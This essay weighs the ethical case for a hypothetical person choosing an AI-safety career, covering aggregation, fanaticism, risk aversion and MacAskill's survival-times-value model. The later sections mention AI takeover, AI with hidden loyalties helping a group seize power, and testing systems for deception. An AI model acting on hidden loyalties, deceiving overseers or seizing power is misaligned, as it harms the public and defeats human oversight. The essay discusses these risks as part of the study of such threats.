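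He might also have special obligations. Suppose he grew up in a poor village whose residents paid for his education because he promised to come back and work for them. They could reasonably say that he owes them something he doesn't owe to people in the year 3000. The argument includes no rule for deciding whether such a promise is minor. It is most convincing for someone with no such ties who would be about equally happy in either career.

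The same reasoning becomes very demanding when people use it to decide how much to give. On the restricted estimate, the $50 spent on a restaurant meal would be enough to save fifty future lives. Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism requires rich people to give away nearly everything while others are starving, but that demand would end if everyone escaped poverty. The demand to protect the far future would last as long as extra money could reduce the risk of catastrophe. People accept sacrifices in wartime partly because they expect the war to end, so the comparison with wartime is imperfect. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure that their argument settles how much people should give in total.

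### Many small claims against a few large ones

Even where the sacrifice is small, the duty depends on adding up benefits across people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that people who doubt such adding up should reject most far-future work. She describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills a man on the track, but only by making the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. One explanation is that nobody bears the combined delay, so each passenger's complaint is much weaker than the man's.

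Curran then imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can pay for either treatment for ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or AI security research. The research would reduce the chance of a disaster killing all 100 million people in a country from one in a million to one in two million. This saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment.

There are two ways to compare the complaints. The first is to look at each person's prospects in advance. Each patient would gain almost certain survival, while each of the 100 million would gain a one-in-2-million increase in their chance of surviving. Theories that never add up complaints favour the patients. Others allow weaker complaints to add up if they are strong enough to be relevant to the stronger ones. For example, many people would save ten people from paralysis rather than one from death.

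Curran decides which complaints are relevant using a test based on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that burden to spare someone else the larger one. Suppose a man sees a child choking across a road, and crossing it carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he has to cross. If so, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to somebody else's near-certain death, and the 100 million complaints together can't outweigh the patients'.

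The second way looks at the people who would actually die. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients'. But an AI disaster would kill everyone or no one, and Arthur can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result of his helping the patients. Curran therefore reduces each of the 100 million complaints in proportion to the tiny difference the research makes, and again finds them too weak to be relevant.

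One could avoid this result by first deciding which complaints are relevant and then discounting them by their probability, so that a possible death would be relevant to an actual one. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only resident. If the resident's possible death counted in full when deciding relevance, the passengers' convenience could never justify the flights, however small the risk.

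*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* treats adding up people's moral importance as a central assumption of longtermism and examines what follows without it. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) disputes that strong longtermism is compatible with plausible alternatives to consequentialism. In Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, he lists anti-aggregative views, the asymmetry and fanaticism as pressing objections, and singles out the first two. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* finds longtermism largely incompatible with contractualism, the view that people must be able to justify their actions to each individual affected.

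Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would excuse too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. So could a voter, or someone deciding whether to reduce their carbon emissions. In at least some of these cases, people seem to have a duty. But Greaves and MacAskill concede that Arthur would be giving up the chance to save many identified people, while nobody in these examples is.

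Adam wouldn't be giving that up either. On the standard figures, a career that did as much as $10 million of spending would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one in ten million. If he became an economist instead, his chance of helping any particular person would also be small. Even a bed net raises a child's chance of survival by only about one in 800, if a net costs $5 and saving a life costs $4,000. That is over 10,000 times better than one in ten million, but it gives the child a far weaker complaint than that of a patient who will die without treatment. Someone who compares prospects in this way might tell Adam to become a surgeon.

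If we look at the people who would actually die, nets do much better, because malaria deaths are largely independent of one another and a large distribution will almost certainly save somebody. The economist's result is closer to that of AI work, since a reform usually either happens or doesn't. But even if the reform has a 1 per cent chance of success, the complaints in its favour are much stronger than those in favour of the AI career.

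Curran concedes that her argument could count against anti-aggregation rather than against longtermism. Protection against floods and earthquakes also only slightly changes the chance of rare disasters, and it would be strange if governments had to neglect it whenever a hospital needed money. She suspects that no theory can consistently require saving the man on the track and also permit work on rare catastrophes. If she is right, someone who rejects all aggregation has to revise much more than their view of the far future. One can still reasonably conclude from her argument that Adam would not wrong any future person by choosing another career.

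### One chance in ten million

Fanaticism is preferring a tiny chance of a vast enough benefit to any certain, modest benefit. Greaves and MacAskill's example is a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The second option saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but choosing it almost certainly means letting the thousand people die and saving no one.

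How close Adam comes to this depends on the figures. His chance of averting an AI catastrophe is one in ten million on the standard figures, which assume a deliberately low 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. It falls to one in 200 million if the next candidate would have done the job 95 per cent as well. If the risk is 5 per cent, his chance is one in 200,000 before allowing for the other candidate. The worry is therefore much less serious for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and that work on it is effective.

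One in ten million is also about the chance that a single vote decides a close national election. Suppose the margin among all other voters is equally likely to be anything from a 5-million-vote win for one side to a 5-million-vote win for the other. The chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is then one in ten million. Most people don't think it fanatical to vote for the sake of better government. But voting takes an hour rather than a forty-year career, and it doesn't usually require leaving someone without help.

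The larger estimates of future lives add another small probability. On the low estimate, Adam's career would produce its benefit only if humanity filled the Solar System, which has a one-in-a-billion chance, and also owed its survival to him. The chance of both is one in 10¹⁶ if the two are independent. The same worry applies to Tarsney's model. The restricted estimate does not depend on such an unlikely future, so a person who dislikes fanaticism should probably use that one.

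Greaves and MacAskill summarise an argument by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas that shows why ignoring very small probabilities, though simplest, is hard to accept. The following example has the same form. The first option saves a thousand people for certain. The second has a 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand, and the third has about a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred thousand. Each step reduces the chance by a hundredth and multiplies the number of lives by ten, so each option seems better than the one before. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion.

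Someone who prefers every option to the previous one has three choices. They can prefer the last option to saving a thousand people for certain, which is fanatical. They can reject one of the steps and hold that, at some point, no number of extra lives could make up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Or they can deny that preferences have to be transitive, so that preferring each option to the one before doesn't commit them to preferring the last to the first.

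Timidity can have odd consequences. One timid view puts an upper limit on how good the world can be, so each extra life adds less value as the total approaches that limit. The value of saving a thousand people would then depend on how many happy people there were in ancient Egypt or distant galaxies. Adam might have to study archaeology before deciding whether to take a risk, even though nothing he does can affect the ancient Egyptians. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in a 2022 paper largely because he found the consequences of rejecting it even harder to believe.

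Accepting fanaticism is an uncomfortable way to justify AI work, though. Under the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a one-in-ten-million chance is worth 10¹⁷ lives in expectation. A speculative project with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of creating 10⁶⁰ happy lives would be worth 10³⁰. A fanatic would have to leave AI safety for that project, and then leave that project for something even less likely. The same principle would require giving money to a stranger who promised a large enough miracle, unless the probability that the stranger would deliver fell at least as fast as the size of the miracle grew.

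A fixed cut-off has a different problem, which is that it excludes small probabilities even when they add up. Suppose people ignored any probability below one in a million. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a driver could dismiss the danger of every 50-mile trip, even though 10,000 such trips would carry a risk of about one in 1,000. Likewise, 10,000 people like Adam might together reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 1,000, yet each would have to count their own contribution as nothing. The two cases aren't quite the same, because the driver's risks add up over one life, whereas each AI researcher has only one career and will probably never avert a catastrophe.

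For this reason the worry has less force against governments than against individuals. A government that spent $1 billion to avert a catastrophe with a probability of one in 100,000 would be acting on a probability ten times the risk of that 500-mile drive. Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals, but they think fanaticism probably doesn't undermine their view there either, since psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

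### Risk aversion and making a difference

Being risk-averse about how the world turns out usually supports preventing disasters, even though people who are uneasy about Adam's odds often describe themselves as risk-averse. Suppose the world will be worth 100 if all goes well and 25 after a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. One project reduces that chance to 6 per cent. Another makes the world better by 3 in either case. Both raise the expected value by 3. A simple way to represent risk aversion is to average the square roots of the outcomes' values, which gives more weight to losses when things are already bad. The first project raises this average by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, so a risk-averse person prefers to make the catastrophe less likely.

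The order reverses if Adam wants to be confident of making a difference personally, because the first project has a 96 per cent chance of changing nothing, while the second is certain to do some good. Wanting that confidence is understandable, and may explain much of the appeal of bed nets. But the people Adam might help have no reason to care whether their safety comes from him or from luck. If everyone insisted on a high chance of making a difference, nobody would work to prevent unlikely disasters, even when their combined efforts would prevent many of them.

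Risk aversion about the world can count against keeping humanity alive, because survival is risky too. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines an argument that people should be cautious when they take risks on behalf of others whose risk attitudes they don't know, and that this makes preventing extinction less desirable. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. One theory of risk aversion starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. Survival is then worth −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, which is worse than extinction.

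This argument is much weaker against work to prevent a terrible future. If AI safety turned some of the −100 futures into good ones, a cautious person would value it at more than its expected value. As with person-affecting views, exactly what Adam's work prevents matters more than the size of the future.

### Dividing weight between moral views

Adam might reasonably conclude that he doesn't know which of these principles are true. Suppose he gives a 20 per cent probability to a moral view on which the AI career is worth 400,000 lives, and 80 per cent to one on which its far-future benefits count for nothing. The economics career is worth 10,000 lives on both views. If he averages across the views as he does across outcomes, the AI career is worth 80,000 lives, eight times as much as the economics career. It would be worth more than the economics career as long as he gave the first view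 a probability above 2.5 per cent.

This method has the same weakness as fanaticism, because a view with enormous stakes can determine the answer even if it is almost certainly false. It also assumes that different moral views measure value on the same scale. A contractualist asks what Adam could justify to each person and may have no total number of lives to put into the average.

He could instead give each view equal influence before weighting it by its probability. If the career a view favors scores 1 on that view and the other scores 0, the AI career gets 0.2 overall and the economics career gets 0.8. This stops a view from dominating just because it involves large numbers, but it ignores how much is at stake on each view. That seems wrong if one of Adam's options might prevent a disaster and the other makes little difference.

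Another approach is to divide resources among causes instead of choosing one. Beckstead suggests that people who dislike the conclusion that the far future is overwhelmingly important should give some weight to other moral perspectives, rather than deny that helping more people matters more. With the same probabilities, a donor might give 20 per cent of a charitable budget to far-future work and 80 per cent to global health. A career is harder to divide, though Adam could take the AI job and donate part of his salary for bed nets.

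## Which kinds of AI work does the far future favour?

Two people can accept every moral principle the thesis needs, agree that AI is the best way to influence the far future, and still recommend different jobs to Adam, mainly because they disagree about how good the future will be if nothing goes badly wrong. One wants him to work on preventing an AI takeover. The other thinks humanity will probably avoid a takeover, and would rather he worked on who then controls AI, or on how people treat conscious software.

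### Survival times value

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, S and F. S is the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction or AI takeover, that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. F is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

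In his example, which is close to his own views, S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

- Removing all risk to survival raises this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible raises it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating every threat to survival. The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last two show how the comparison changes under other views.

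| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect use of survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

MacAskill adds that the futures saved by preventing a disaster may be worse than average, because a world that only just avoids disaster is probably badly coordinated. If a rescued future were worth 5 per cent of the best instead of 10, making survival certain would add only 0.01 and the ratio would be 72.

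These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. Survival work still does more good if the same effort would solve more than 36 times as large a share of the survival problem as of the problem of improving the futures in which humanity survives. On the standard figures, Adam's career in AI safety would raise the chance of survival by about one in ten million. To do as much good by improving those futures, he would have to raise F by one in 80 million. That is a smaller change, but it isn't obvious that one career could make it.

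Because the two factors multiply, each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. If S doubled from 40 to 80 per cent, every improvement in F would be worth twice as much.

### Why a surviving future might fall short

The case for improving the future depends on F being low. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, argue that it is low in two more essays in the same series. They think the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to find and aim for.

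Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" that many people would call close to perfect. A hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and war and most suffering are gone. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a utopia confined to one system would achieve almost none of the possible value.

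That "if" is a serious weakness in the case for a low F. MacAskill admitted to doubts of his own in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He compared a certain common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble is worth twice as much in expectation, yet he found taking it problematic. He thinks that if there is a limit to how good things can get, a utopia in this solar system would probably be more than halfway to that limit. F could then be high, and protecting survival would matter more.

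At the other extreme, Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, told the symposium that he expects a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001 per cent of all possible value. He thinks our descendants will fill space with human-like minds and useful machines instead of whatever produces the most value per unit of energy. On his numbers, raising the chance of using one per cent of the universe ideally by one percentage point is worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. MacAskill objected that this implies people with John's values will control at most a millionth of all resources. John conceded that he should be humbler and suggested a case in which they might control one part in 600, though he said he was making the numbers up. Because guesses can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, any precise value of F deserves little trust.

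F can be low without exotic values, though. Suppose several groups divide up the stars, and the groups that use their stars well hold only a fifth of the total. The future would be worth roughly a fifth of the best possible one. Slightly increasing the share that is used well would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses such cases against Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main counterexample, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Without the government, the future's expected value is 99 per cent of what it would be if survival were certain, compared with 95 per cent with the government.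 Maxipok still favours the government, even though it is the better choice only if the extinction risk is above 5 per cent.

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples would not refute it, but common ones would. The counterexamples are measures that make humanity safer but also make the future permanently worse, and it is hard to say how common they are. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends a wider focus on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. AI takeover would qualify, and so might the first laws on the status of digital minds.

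### If something else replaced humanity

Preventing extinction is also worth less if another civilisation would replace humanity, which MacAskill thinks is likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75 per cent less if the replacement were as good as a human civilisation on average. If the replacement were much better, preventing human extinction might not help the far future at all.

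A 75 per cent cut to the estimate is small compared with the other uncertainties. With 10¹⁸ future lives, spending on pandemics would save 50 lives per $100 instead of 200, which is still far more than bed nets would save. The cut matters more when longtermists compare their own projects with one another.

Mogensen is less sure that anything would replace humanity on Earth. In Tremlett's symposium, he said it was reasonably plausible that evolution has no general tendency to produce species that accumulate technology over generations. If so, an engineered pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals might permanently end advanced civilisation here. By contrast, Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argues that if the universe holds many valuable alien civilisations, it is about as likely to go well with or without humans, so longtermism no longer helps anyone decide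 what to do. This seems too strong because, as John pointed out about aliens in general, people can influence what humanity does with its share of the universe but not what aliens do with theirs.

The discount doesn't fully apply to AI takeover, because the AI systems would take humanity's place and might keep everyone else out. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* concludes that if human and alien civilisations are about equally good, work on nuclear war and pandemics loses much of its long-run value, and the priority becomes ensuring that a spacefaring human civilisation has aligned AI. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* reaches a similar ranking by arguing that humanity's present approach to AI will probably lead to much worse outcomes than a random alien species would produce.

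Both arguments rely on judging how good different civilisations would be, and MacAskill thinks many longtermists do this selectively. They are confident that a future run by AI would be worse than one run by people, but say that nobody can tell whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. One could reply that human-run futures are much more like each other than like an AI-run future. MacAskill answers that they could still differ enormously in value.

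The value of a future run by AI depends heavily on whether the AI systems would be conscious. MacAskill told the symposium he was at least 80 per cent confident that many would be if AI took over. On his view, some AI-run futures might have considerable value, and work to improve them could be worthwhile even if humans lost control. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single system that felt nothing, which would make takeover about as bad for the far future as extinction.

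### What work on better futures involves

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists six areas beyond preventing takeover and pandemics: preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing space, giving AI good values, deciding what rights AI should have, and using AI to improve reasoning and cooperation.

The first kind of work, preventing AI-assisted power grabs, is closest to existing safety work. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have hidden loyalties, or the group might have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The proposed defences include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives'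 access, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Testing a system for secret loyalties probably takes many of the same skills as testing it for deception, so Adam could move between the two problems.

Alignment alone doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that reliably does what its owner intends would be very useful to a dictator. MacAskill therefore wants researchers to give AI good and reflective values, and also to make it "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction.

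The argument for working on digital minds is that most future minds may be digital, so the first rules about them could affect more beings than any earlier law. MacAskill doesn't think anyone yet knows what rights AI should have, and recommends that early decisions expire unless governments renew them. He also suggests that rights to good treatment and payment for work could give AI systems less reason to seize power. Such rights might also slow AI development, though countries that granted them could fall behind those that didn't.

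Space matters partly because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured much of this energy first could outgrow every rival without fighting. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests adding clauses to new space treaties to make claims beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or adopting norms that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

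*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, April 2026) invited Forum readers to question Moorhouse about the series. In the resulting *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding space treaties to hold. He still thought the subject worth studying, because orbital data centres might affect how AGI develops and because most physical resources are in space. These are reasons for a few people to do research, but if treaties can't be expected to hold, it is unclear what a larger field would achieve.

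Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent for temporary rules. Its founding countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms would not last.

MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined these ideas deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful. Some also conflict. Building AGI through one international project could stop a single country from dominating the world, but would create one extremely powerful organisation. Helping democracies stay ahead of autocracies could worsen an arms race and so raise the risk of takeover.

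### The case for putting survival first

MacAskill calls tractability, or how much progress extra effort brings, the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that improving the future is roughly as high a priority as protecting survival. A safety researcher can test whether a method detects deception in today's models, but it is much harder to test whether a treaty clause will improve the use of distant stars.

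He is optimistic for several reasons. He says that problems differ less in tractability than in size or neglect, and that it is too early to be sure a problem is hopeless when hardly anyone has worked on it. He is most persuaded by the history of AI safety, which looked so speculative a decade ago that there were almost no jobs or projects to fund. He doubted then that it was tractable, and now thinks he was wrong. This is a fair precedent, but people are more likely to remember neglected fields that succeeded than those that came to nothing.

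He also expects society to protect humanity's survival better than the quality of its future. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, from which he infers that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for ordinary regulation could support this inference. Actual spending on AI safety has been a tiny fraction of that sum, so even if Americans are willing to pay that much, their willingness may not do much to reduce the risk. And people who want power do not neglect the control of AI. John described efforts to change the world's trajectory as, roughly, long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Anyone trying to distribute power more widely will meet determined opponents.

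Another objection is that most reforms, unlike extinction, don't last. Mogensen argued in the symposium that the effects of efforts to improve values or institutions are much more likely to fade unless a lock-in comes soon. MacAskill accepted that most of the long-run effect comes through later lock-ins, but thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. In the model, if an improvement made today has a one-in-three chance of surviving until a lock-in makes it permanent, the advantage of 36 to 1 falls to 12 to 1.

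Humanity might also improve without special effort. One participant suggested that people will condemn factory farming once they no longer depend on it, and that better-informed people will settle many of their moral disagreements. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether growing wealth could also lead people to do good. People benefit less and less from extra spending on themselves, so very rich descendants with even a weak wish to do good might devote nearly all their wealth to it. But they might instead build endless temples to a favourite god, or compete to be the richest person alive. An immortal dictator could refuse to hear any argument that might change his mind. Even so, convergence is hard to rule out. Someone who gave it an even chance, and thought F would be 90 per cent with convergence and 10 per cent without, should use the average, 50 per cent. The ratio would then be 4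 to 1, which a modest advantage in tractability could reverse.

Colbourn objected that any plan to protect good institutions with AI must first solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, which he said nobody had shown to be possible. He put the chance that misaligned AI destroys all life on Earth this century at about 90 per cent unless governments stop its development. John replied with a toy example in which doom is 90 per cent likely but the best futures are 1,000 times as good as the default. In the survival-times-value model, improving the future is still a problem 111 times as large as preventing doom. Colbourn then asked why securing survival now would mean losing the thousandfold improvement forever.

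If humanity can survive first and improve things later, Adam should concentrate on survival. But if who controls AI and what they do with it will both be settled in the same few years, waiting could lose most of the gain. The case for working on better futures now therefore depends much more on early lock-in than the case for preventing extinction does.

### Preventing the worst futures

Some longtermists prioritise s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill counts these under Flourishing and says they could be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how tractable the risks are. They are easy to overlook in his model, because an average of 10 per cent could include a small chance of something far worse than extinction.

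Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and an ordinary free one is worth 10, in line with MacAskill's example. The values below for takeover, dictatorship and vast suffering are invented. The last column shows the benefit of shifting one percentage point of probability from each outcome to an ordinary free future.

| Outcome | Value | Benefit of one point less |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, and nothing replaces humanity | 0 | 0.10 |
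| Extinction, with a 75% chance of an equally good replacement | 7.5 | 0.025 |
| AI takeover | 1 | 0.09 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 3 | 0.07 |
| Vast suffering | −100 | 1.10 |

Moving one point from ordinary futures to the best one would be worth 0.90. Takeover and dictatorship are close enough here that the choice should depend on where Adam could make more progress. Swapping their values would reverse their order, and there is little evidence about either value.

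Preventing vast suffering looks by far the most valuable, but only if its probability is high enough to reduce by a full percentage point. If the probability were 0.01 per cent, eliminating the risk would be worth 0.011, about an eighth of the benefit of making takeover one percentage point less likely. John gave suffering a low priority because he expected it to account for very little of how our descendants use their energy. But he also found the worst extremes more terrible than the best ones are wonderful, and worried that most of the stakes might lie there.

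A high enough chance of vast suffering would remove the case for survival work, because survival would then make things worse in expectation. On the table's values, this would happen if more than about one in eleven surviving futures contained vast suffering and the rest were ordinary. The threshold would be far lower on the view that goodness has a low upper limit but badness has none. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, reaches a similar priority from a person-affecting view, because the beings who will exist if humanity survives could far outnumber the people whom extinction would kill.

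Widening moral concern is one way to make such futures less likely. A commenter in the symposium pointed out that people might create digital minds to use them, which could mean making them suffer, but also that moral concern has expanded over time and might come to include them. If that will happen anyway, Adam can contribute little. But factory farming has lasted partly because ending it has costs, and the owners of profitable digital workers would have a similar reason to resist extending moral concern to them.

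### How longtermists divide

During *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025), the Forum's readers voted on whether extra work does more good by making extinction less likely than by making surviving futures more valuable. Despite his extreme estimates, John placed himself at 36 per cent disagreement, a mild preference for improving the future.

The votes are hard to interpret because the wording defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a world run by AI systems could count as survival. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in that sense at well under 1 per cent this century, while MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return towards it at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. MacAskill warned that on this definition most AI safety work is about making surviving futures better, though his own model counts takeover as survival.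 A voter in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* likewise called AI risk almost entirely a matter of the value of futures in which "we" survive, and also thought it deserved the most attention. Someone who wanted Adam to work on alignment could therefore have voted either way.

MacAskill proposed asking instead about four kinds of work: making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better. People may still agree on much of what to do. One participant found it surprisingly hard to name work that only one side would support, because a more careful transition to advanced AI would both reduce the risk of takeover and improve what follows. He thought those focused on extinction would put somewhat more emphasis on methods for controlling AI, and the others on digital minds. Five years earlier,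 in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd had similarly said that longtermists of every kind want some effort on each approach and differ mainly over the proportions.

People's priorities can also differ from how they rank the options. John thinks improving the future matters far more in expectation, but he puts more of his own resources into preventing extinction. He said this is partly because he doesn't want to die in his thirties.

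## Would AI work still rank first if only people alive now counted?

Tyler John doesn't want to die in his thirties, and that is a reason to prevent extinction even if future generations don't count. Several writers think reasons like his are enough to put AI work first. If they are right, Adam can do so while ignoring the million-year forecasts and the disputes about people who may never exist.

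### The danger to people now alive

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that anyone under about 50 might die in an AI catastrophe, along with everyone they know. He relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. People can want to prevent that catastrophe without accepting that someone born in the year 30,000 matters as much as they do. He added that the average longtermist project on pandemics or nuclear war also aims to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

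In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggests that at least a 1 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic doing so, would justify most of what longtermists recommend. He doubts total utilitarianism and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but says none of this has important implications for what he does. Matthew Yglesias likewise wrote, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

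*A case against strong longtermism* attributes to Alexander and Yglesias the view that strong longtermism has no real practical applications. Alexander's own claim was slightly weaker. He thinks real choices rarely look like the one he imagined, between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for the people alive at the time, but removing the risk of war is much better if later generations also count.

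But a danger can be well worth reducing without being the best thing to work on. Whether AI work still ranks first depends on how much it costs to save a living person by making a catastrophe less likely.

### The sum for eight billion people

Greaves and MacAskill's inputs are a 0.1 per cent risk of AI catastrophe and $1 billion of spending that removes one hundredth of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the spending would save 80,000 of them in expectation, or one for every $12,500. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so they save about three times as many lives per dollar.

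If the risk is 5 per cent, the median estimate in the surveys of AI researchers, the same $1 billion saves 4 million people at $250 each, 16 times as many as it would save if spent on nets. The two options break even when the risk is about 0.3 per cent. The table shows how much the comparison depends on what the money achieves.

| Share of AI risk that $1 billion averts | Break-even risk | Cost per life at 0.1% risk | At 1% risk | At 5% risk |
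|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | $1,250 | $125 | $25 |
| 1% | 0.3% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $250 |
| 0.1% | 3% | $125,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.01% | 31% | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $25,000 |

Nanda's 1 per cent threshold is therefore high enough if $1 billion averts 1 per cent of the risk, but too low if it averts 0.1 per cent. His threshold for pandemics looks much too low if a 1 per cent cut in the risk costs $250 billion, a cautious estimate, because preventing extinction would then cost about $3 million per living person saved. The same programme would also prevent smaller pandemics, and that benefit could be worth more than the cut in extinction risk.

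Karnofsky's position fits the table better. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on Cold Takes, he says he is convinced that AI risk deserves attention mostly because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected. He is less sure that such risks would be worth working on if they were very small.

The calculation overstates the case for AI work in two ways. First, a commenter on *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* noted that people now alive will gradually die of other causes over the century, and that survivors will have fewer years left to lose. If a net gives a small child 60 more years, while a catastrophe tomorrow would cost the average person 40, counting years instead of lives raises the break-even risk from 0.3 to about 0.5 per cent. For a catastrophe in 2080, it would be much higher. Second, an AI takeover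 might not kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity on average, the break-even risk would double.

The result is worse for Adam than for a donor. If his work is worth $8 million in donations, as before, it saves 640 living people at a 0.1 per cent risk and 32,000 at 5 per cent. If the next candidate would do the job 95 per cent as well, Adam adds only 32 or 1,600 lives saved. His career as an economist was worth 10,000 lives, so on these invented figures he should choose economics even if the risk is 5 per cent. The AI career would win at that risk only if the next candidate were less than about 70 per cent as good as he is.

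### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments spend far more than $4,000 to save a life, so their threshold is much easier to pass. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method US agencies already use for road safety and pollution:

1. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85 per cent per decade.
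2. An American alive today then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

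About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the measures would be worth their cost even if nobody else counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. With a more typical value of life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

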